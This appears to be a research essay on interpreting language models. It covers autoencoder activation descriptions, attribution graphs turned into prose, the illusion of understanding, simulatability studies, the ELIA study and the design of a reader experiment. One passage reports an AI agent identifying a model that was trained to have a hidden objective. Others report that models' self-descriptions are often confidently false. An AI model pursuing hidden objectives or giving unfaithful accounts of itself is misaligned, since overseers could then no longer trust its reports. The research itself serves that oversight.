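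A good reconstruction does not guarantee that each sentence is true, because the reward is for the description as a whole. Suppose the text is about Korean royal records, and the description gets the topic right but names the wrong king. The reconstructor may get most of what it needs from the topic, so the wrong name reduces the reward very little. A false statement can even improve the reconstruction. If the verbaliser mentioned silk whenever the text was about wheat, the reconstructor could learn that "silk" means wheat.

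In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers in the MATS AI safety training programme tried to produce this failure in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They replaced the usual starting summaries with ones that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, the autoencoder that started from these summaries explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, but an AI judge rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text as true. The normal autoencoder was also unreliable, with 7.6 per cent of its claims rated true, down from 21 per cent before the reconstruction training.

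A few accurate words may have been enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude made things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder whose starting summaries contained only that paragraph reached 67 per cent.

Larger models do better. For the autoencoder trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the text's themes were true, but only 28 per cent of claims about names and 24 per cent about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens. These percentages cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are more interesting, but there are no known answers to check them against.

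Researchers can test descriptions of a model's activations by intervening on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two. About half the time, the model finished the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the activation represented the rabbit theme, but not that every sentence in the description was accurate.

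In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator. An attribution graph then showed features for both answers feeding into the output, with 491 outweighing 492. The descriptions quickly provided a hypothesis, but each covers only one activation, so it can't show how two influences compete.

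### What the words leave out and what they add

Weights are the easiest thing to lose when a graph is put into words, since a label such as "Texas" has no number attached. Adding numbers helps only if they measure the right quantity. Mahale's language model wrote that attention head L9H9 gives 66.5 per cent of its attention to Mary, and a reader could easily mistake this for the head's causal effect on the answer, which was measured at 17.4 per cent.

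Parallel routes are lost when software processes a graph's nodes without its arrows. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini group features, at 3 to 6 cents per small graph, using only a written description of each feature. The model had no information about the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or their influence on one another, so it could not distinguish two groups that work side by side from two that work in sequence. Anyone who turned such groups into a paragraph would have to guess the order, and "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is the obvious guess. On arithmetic prompts, the groups were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

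Automatic methods also leave out many nodes. ADAG's figure of the Dallas circuit shows only the 50 strongest connections between groups and omits any group without one of these connections. Patel and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to discard features that reflect only grammar. It grouped about 208 of the roughly 585 features in each larger graph. Leaving out grammar makes sense for a question about capitals but would be a mistake when explaining why the model chose a plural verb. The software also sometimes drops features that matter. In two of the three prompts where it found no group for the intermediate state or country, the graph contained the right features.

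Invented detail is most likely when the language model has learned about the subject in training. Any capable model has learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it could write "the model first identifies Texas" even if the graph had no "Texas" features. A simple test would be to delete those features from the graph and see whether the summary still mentions Texas. To find missing routes, researchers could use the autoencoder's method and have a second model redraw the graph from the summary. The second model might fill in some arrows from its own training, so circuits with made-up names would be a better test than the Dallas circuit.

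### When the reader is a language model

Circuit Oracle's agents read attribution graphs through software tools rather than as drawings, so they don't benefit from having related facts close together on a page. But they can request a list of everything that feeds into "say Austin", much like the archivists' index that Waszek describes. Because they can look up one part at a time, they can work with a graph whose thousands of connections would be unreadable as a picture.

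*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph made for this kind of reader, though it represents logs of AI agents working together rather than neural circuits. One language model turns the log of a failed task into a graph. Another moves through the graph to find the step that went wrong, opening the original log entries as needed. The graph is "designed as an interface rather than a summary", so it doesn't have to contain everything the reader will need. A person could use it too, but would probably tire of opening entries.

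Prose can also be useful when the reader is a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why another model behaved oddly. For an earlier study, researchers had trained that model to have a hidden objective. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the agent could identify the cause even without access to the training data. A tool for inspecting individual features did not reliably help. Neither tool was a circuit graph, so the experiment doesn't compare graphs with prose. The descriptions also contained many false details. An agent can partly filter these out by reading hundreds of descriptions and looking for what recurs, which few people would have the patience to do.

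ADAG has the opposite problem if its descriptions are meant for people, because it keeps the wording that works best for a language model. The ADAG paper does not test whether the descriptions help people understand a circuit better, unlike the paper on ELIA, another tool that explains circuits in words.

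## How can one tell whether a reader has understood?

Suppose someone reads an explanation of the Dallas circuit and rates it five out of five for clarity. They feel sure they understand it, and they can name all four groups of features. But when an experimenter asks what the model would answer if researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones, they say "Austin" instead of "Sacramento". Despite their high rating, confidence and recall, they can't use the explanation to predict the model's answer.

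Ratings show whether readers like an explanation and feel they understand it, but it takes a retention test to measure whether they remember it and a transfer test to measure whether they can use it. Ratings are the easiest to collect, so it would be convenient if they predicted the test results.

### Why people overestimate what they understand

Many people think they know how a zip works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their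 understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). A later analysis of the same data estimated the effect at *d* = 0.49. The usual explanation is that people mistake a rough grasp of what causes what for knowledge of the steps in between. Experts do this too. In one study, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday devices.

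People may rate their understanding lower after attempting an explanation because the attempt made them more cautious, rather than because they found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) found that people who saw a device's internal parts rated their understanding lower than people who saw the device from outside. A reader of a full attribution graph might therefore feel less sure than a reader of the simplified figure, even after learning more.

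The illusion also occurs with explanations of AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did, but were more prone to feel satisfied without good reason.

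### Completing a diagram before judging oneself

Readers judge their understanding better if they have to produce something first. Researchers often measure the accuracy of these judgments by asking each reader to predict their test scores for several texts, then correlating the predictions with the actual scores. This correlation, called *relative accuracy*, is a perfect 1 for someone who predicts 5, 4 and 3 correct answers on three texts and gets 3, 2 and 1. They know which text they understood best, although they overestimated every score by two.

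Van Loon and colleagues had middle-school pupils read texts and complete a partly drawn diagram for each before judging how well they had understood it. The relative accuracy of these judgments was higher than among pupils who did not fill in diagrams (*d* = 0.75). This makes sense for a causal diagram, because a reader who can't fill in the box between "Dallas" and "say Austin" has direct evidence of a missing step.

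In *Causal diagramming to improve students' monitoring accuracy and text comprehension*, Braumann, van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2024) accept that completing causal diagrams improves students' judgement of their own understanding "to some extent". To improve it further, they ran two experiments, with 98 and 177 secondary-school students, in which they told some students to score their diagrams against a correct version. This made no difference, perhaps because students compared the two anyway. Students who completed the diagram immediately after reading understood the text better than those who did it later.

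A finished diagram does not have the same benefit. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (Wiley, George and Griffin, 2025) describes an earlier study in which pupils who made their own concept maps judged their own understanding more accurately than pupils who received ready-made ones. The paper's own analysis covered an experiment in which 188 college students read six textbook excerpts on topics such as cave formation. Some students had illustrations for every excerpt, some for half of them and some for none. Half the students also had to sketch the processes as they read.

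Among students who did not sketch, relative accuracy was worse when half the excerpts had illustrations than when none did (*d* = 0.62). Illustrations made no significant difference for students who sketched, and these students had better relative accuracy overall and scored higher on the test. But the average correlation across all students was only 0.19, and sketching did not significantly reduce overconfidence. A blank diagram can help readers identify which parts they have not understood, but researchers still can't rely on readers' own reports.

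### Testing whether people can predict a model

*Simulatability* is how well a person given an explanation of a model can predict what the model will do. It is a kind of transfer test, and it suits neural networks because an experimenter can run the model to check the prediction.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests of how well people can predict a model's output. In *forward simulation*, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output on an edited version of that input.

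People can do well on such tests without understanding the model. An explanation may give the answer away, or people may solve the task themselves and assume the model is right. For example, almost anyone who knows the capital of Texas can predict "Austin" for the Dallas prompt. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs without explanations, chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after showing the explanations.

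The participants were 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in any comparison. LIME, which gives each part of the input a weight, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. A method that showed people a similar example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 10 points, from 63 per cent. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points, and one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance.

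The students also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so a modest link is still possible.

One failure resembles the problem with arrows that don't show how causes combine. The model had rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and one method gave the presence of that word as a sufficient condition for the rating. The edited review had "teary" instead, along with other changes, and the model rated it negative. The explanation didn't help with the edited review, because a reader can't infer from a sufficient condition what happens without it.

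Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested 3,800 people in four experiments on the prices of New York flats. Everyone saw the same predictions from a model, but the model appeared to use either two facts about a flat or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. In the first experiment, people who could see the two-fact formula predicted the model's output best. Their advantage may have come partly from arithmetic, since the formula was on the screen.

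People who could see the two-fact model's formula followed its good predictions no more closely than people given the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. Seeing either model's formula made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the flat was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage, so the formula had probably distracted people from noticing the odd combination. Predicting a model's output and spotting its mistakes are therefore different skills, and a good test should measure both.

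Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to test heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. Some people studied five pictures with heat maps and the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new pictures, and repeated this twice. They did not see heat maps while predicting, so the heat maps could not give away the answers. Other groups studied the same pictures without heat maps, or with heat maps unrelated to the classifier.

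The results depended on the task. One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. In the last round, people who had studied the best kind of heat map predicted its answers 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people who had studied none. Some heat maps also helped, though less, with two families of leaves, but none helped with two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image the classifier uses but not which features of that part matter. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which ear shape indicates which fox.

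The heat maps that scored highest for faithfulness were not the most useful to people, and more faithful maps may even have been less useful. So people may not be able to use an accurate circuit graph, and researchers have to test separately whether they can.

### Recent tests with people and language models

Recent work covers explanations that language models write about their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. People predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. They predicted more accurately with the explanation, although part of the gain may have come from a second try. Hong and Roth also had two language models make such predictions, using explanations from GPT-4 and two other models.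 The explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, probably because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them.

People's confidence in their answers is some evidence of understanding, but it can't replace a test. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people saw explanations of a model that identifies birds and predicted its choices. On a four-point scale, their confidence averaged 2.95 when they were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong. The study counted a prediction as correct if it matched the model's choice, even when the model had misidentified the bird. This is the right way to score simulatability, because the aim is to predict what the model will choose.

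Using a language model as the reader, as Arora and colleagues did to score ADAG's descriptions, is cheaper than recruiting people, but a model can use the same shortcuts. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that on several data sets such readers could predict a classifier's answers more than 70 per cent of the time without seeing any explanation or example. Always choosing the correct category would have scored 50 per cent. Hiding the category names did not solve the problem, because the highest score then went to an "explanation" that only revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's errors and always testing an uninformative explanation of that kind for comparison. Both precautions would also improve tests on people.

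A wrong explanation can do more harm to a capable reader than to a weaker one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict what would change that behaviour. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They helped the weaker models but misled the stronger ones, which predicted better without them.

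A correct prediction doesn't prove that a reader understood the explanation, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out. A reader could predict "Sacramento" after the California swap because it is the capital of California, without knowing how the features are connected. The experimenter should also ask the reader which links led to the answer.

### What the ELIA study found

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, a web application that presents analyses of a language model to non-specialists. The model is OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One page has a heat map of how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the answer. Another places the prompt on a three-dimensional map of tasks, such as translating words or naming capitals. The last shows a traced circuit as a graph of labelled features,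 arranged by layer. On each page, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes an explanation based on the picture and a summary of the data.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, used all three pages. The session took about an hour. They rated the pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

| Experience with language models | Average score |
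|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 |
| Expert | 1.00 |

The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding across levels of experience. In the published abstract, they make the stronger claim that it "effectively leveled the playing field".

The study can't show this, because every participant had the generated text. The students might have scored just as well with only the graphs or only the text. Eidt and Feldhus also report that users frequently relied on the facilitator for context.

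The scores were also too close to the maximum to reveal much. With nine questions, a novice average of 0.95 means about one mistake for every two people. If the questions were easy, people with very different levels of understanding could all have got nearly everything right.

Experience may still have made a difference, even though the correlation was not significant. Scores rose with experience, with a correlation of 0.30, but with 18 people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30.

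The students' comments are more informative. Students were often overwhelmed by pages that showed too much at once, such as the main circuit graph. They praised a tool that isolates the connections around one feature, and asked for summaries and tooltips. They also rated the circuit and task-map pages higher than the heat-map page. These responses help identify what to redesign, but they show what the students liked and found easy rather than whether they understood.

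Eidt and Feldhus also checked the generated text against the underlying data. Qwen2.5-VL-72B first split its own text into separate claims. A program compared claims about numbers and connections with the data, and Qwen judged whether the more abstract claims were plausible.

| Page | Claims that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 181 of 204 | 89% |
| Task map | 150 of 155 | 97% |
| Circuit | 297 of 308 | 96% |

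Eidt and Feldhus describe the circuit scores as "uniformly perfect", but 11 of the 308 claims failed in their own table. Some claims also passed for poor reasons. For example, Qwen accepted the claim that high activity in the late layers suggested the model was confident in its output because late layers generally combine information to finalise the output, which is not evidence of confidence on this prompt.

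Other claims passed because they matched the features' labels. For example, a claim about "country names" in layer 31 matched a feature there labeled "Identifying country names". But Qwen had written the labels too, so a wrong label would have produced a wrong claim that still passed. The checks also cover only what the text includes, so they would not catch a missing route.

A separate test gives better evidence about the graphs. Eidt and Feldhus found that disabling the features and paths ELIA had picked out changed the probability of the model's output much more than disabling random ones. This supports ELIA's choice of features and paths, but not the sentences describing them.

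### A better test on the Dallas circuit

An experiment could compare four groups of readers. One would get the graph, one the prose and one both. The fourth would see only the prompt and the model's answer, to show how well people do by guessing. Everyone would also have a list of states and their capitals, so that the test didn't depend on knowledge of geography.

The experimenters could match the information in the two versions by asking one person to redraw the graph from the prose and another to write out every fact in the graph. They would then have to add any fact that appeared in only one version to the other, or remove it. The graph would need a key explaining its arrows, and the prose would have to state which groups have no direct link. The combined version could divide the facts between graph and text, as long as it added none. All the groups of readers would have the same amount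 of time.

The experimenters would also have to know the right answers. They could run every intervention on Gemma-2-2B, which anyone can download, before writing the questions. The answers below come from the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the experimenters would need to confirm them in Gemma.

| Skill | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | By which routes does "Dallas" affect "say Austin"? | Through "Texas", and directly |
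| Intervention | If researchers suppress "capital", what happens to "Texas"? | It stays largely unchanged |
| Either-or condition | If researchers suppress "Texas", is the direct route enough to produce "Austin"? | To be measured first |
| Unseen prompt | If the prompt names Oakland instead, which features replace "Texas"? | "California" |
| Finding an error | The explanation has a link from "capital" to "Texas". Which result contradicts it? | Suppressing "capital" barely affects "Texas" |

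For the either-or question, both versions would have to state the rule the experimenters found, for example with "or" on the graph and "either" in the prose. The question would then test whether readers can apply the rule.

The error question needs an explanation with the same false link added to the graph and the prose. The experimenters could also use real failures. Birardi and Paulo tried to change Gemma's answer from each of the other 49 state capitals to "Austin" and failed for nine. Readers could see a mixture of successes and failures and say whether each result fits the explanation. Half the results should fit, so that a reader who always says "yes" scores only 50 per cent.

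Readers would answer half the questions from memory and half with the explanation in front of them, because a graph may be easy to consult but hard to remember. The experimenters would swap the two sets between readers. Before the test, readers would rate how much they liked the explanation and how well they understood it, and predict their score. The experimenters could then check whether the version readers prefer is the one they can use.

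### How many readers the test needs

In the 39 studies of text and graphics, adding graphics improved comprehension by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, so *d* = 0.4 is a reasonable difference to look for. The usual target is 80 per cent *power*, which means an 80 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real.

With *n* readers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, is √(2/*n*). To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Random variation will push the observed difference above or below the true one. For it to clear that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives

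*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² = 15.68 / 0.16 = 98.

A slightly more exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from the data, gives about 100 readers per group, or 400 for all four. Gaviria and Corredor report that detecting an effect of 0.49 takes 64 people per group, and the formula gives 65.

Those 100 readers are enough for one planned comparison, such as graph against prose. Comparing three groups, given the graph, the prose or both, takes three tests, and a standard correction for the extra chances of a false positive raises the number needed to about 130 per group. If the true difference were only 0.2, a single comparison would need almost 400 readers per group. Splitting ELIA's 18 students into two groups of nine would give 80 per cent power only for a difference of about 1.4 or more, which is larger than almost any effect in this field.

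Testing whether experts and novices need different formats would take even more people. Detecting a graph advantage that is 0.4 standard deviations larger for one kind of reader than for the other would take about 200 readers in each of four groups, including 400 experts in total. It would be more practical to study only experts and have each one read one circuit as a graph and another as prose, with the formats swapped for half of them. If a person's scores on the two circuits had a correlation of 0.5, about 50 experts would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the formats.
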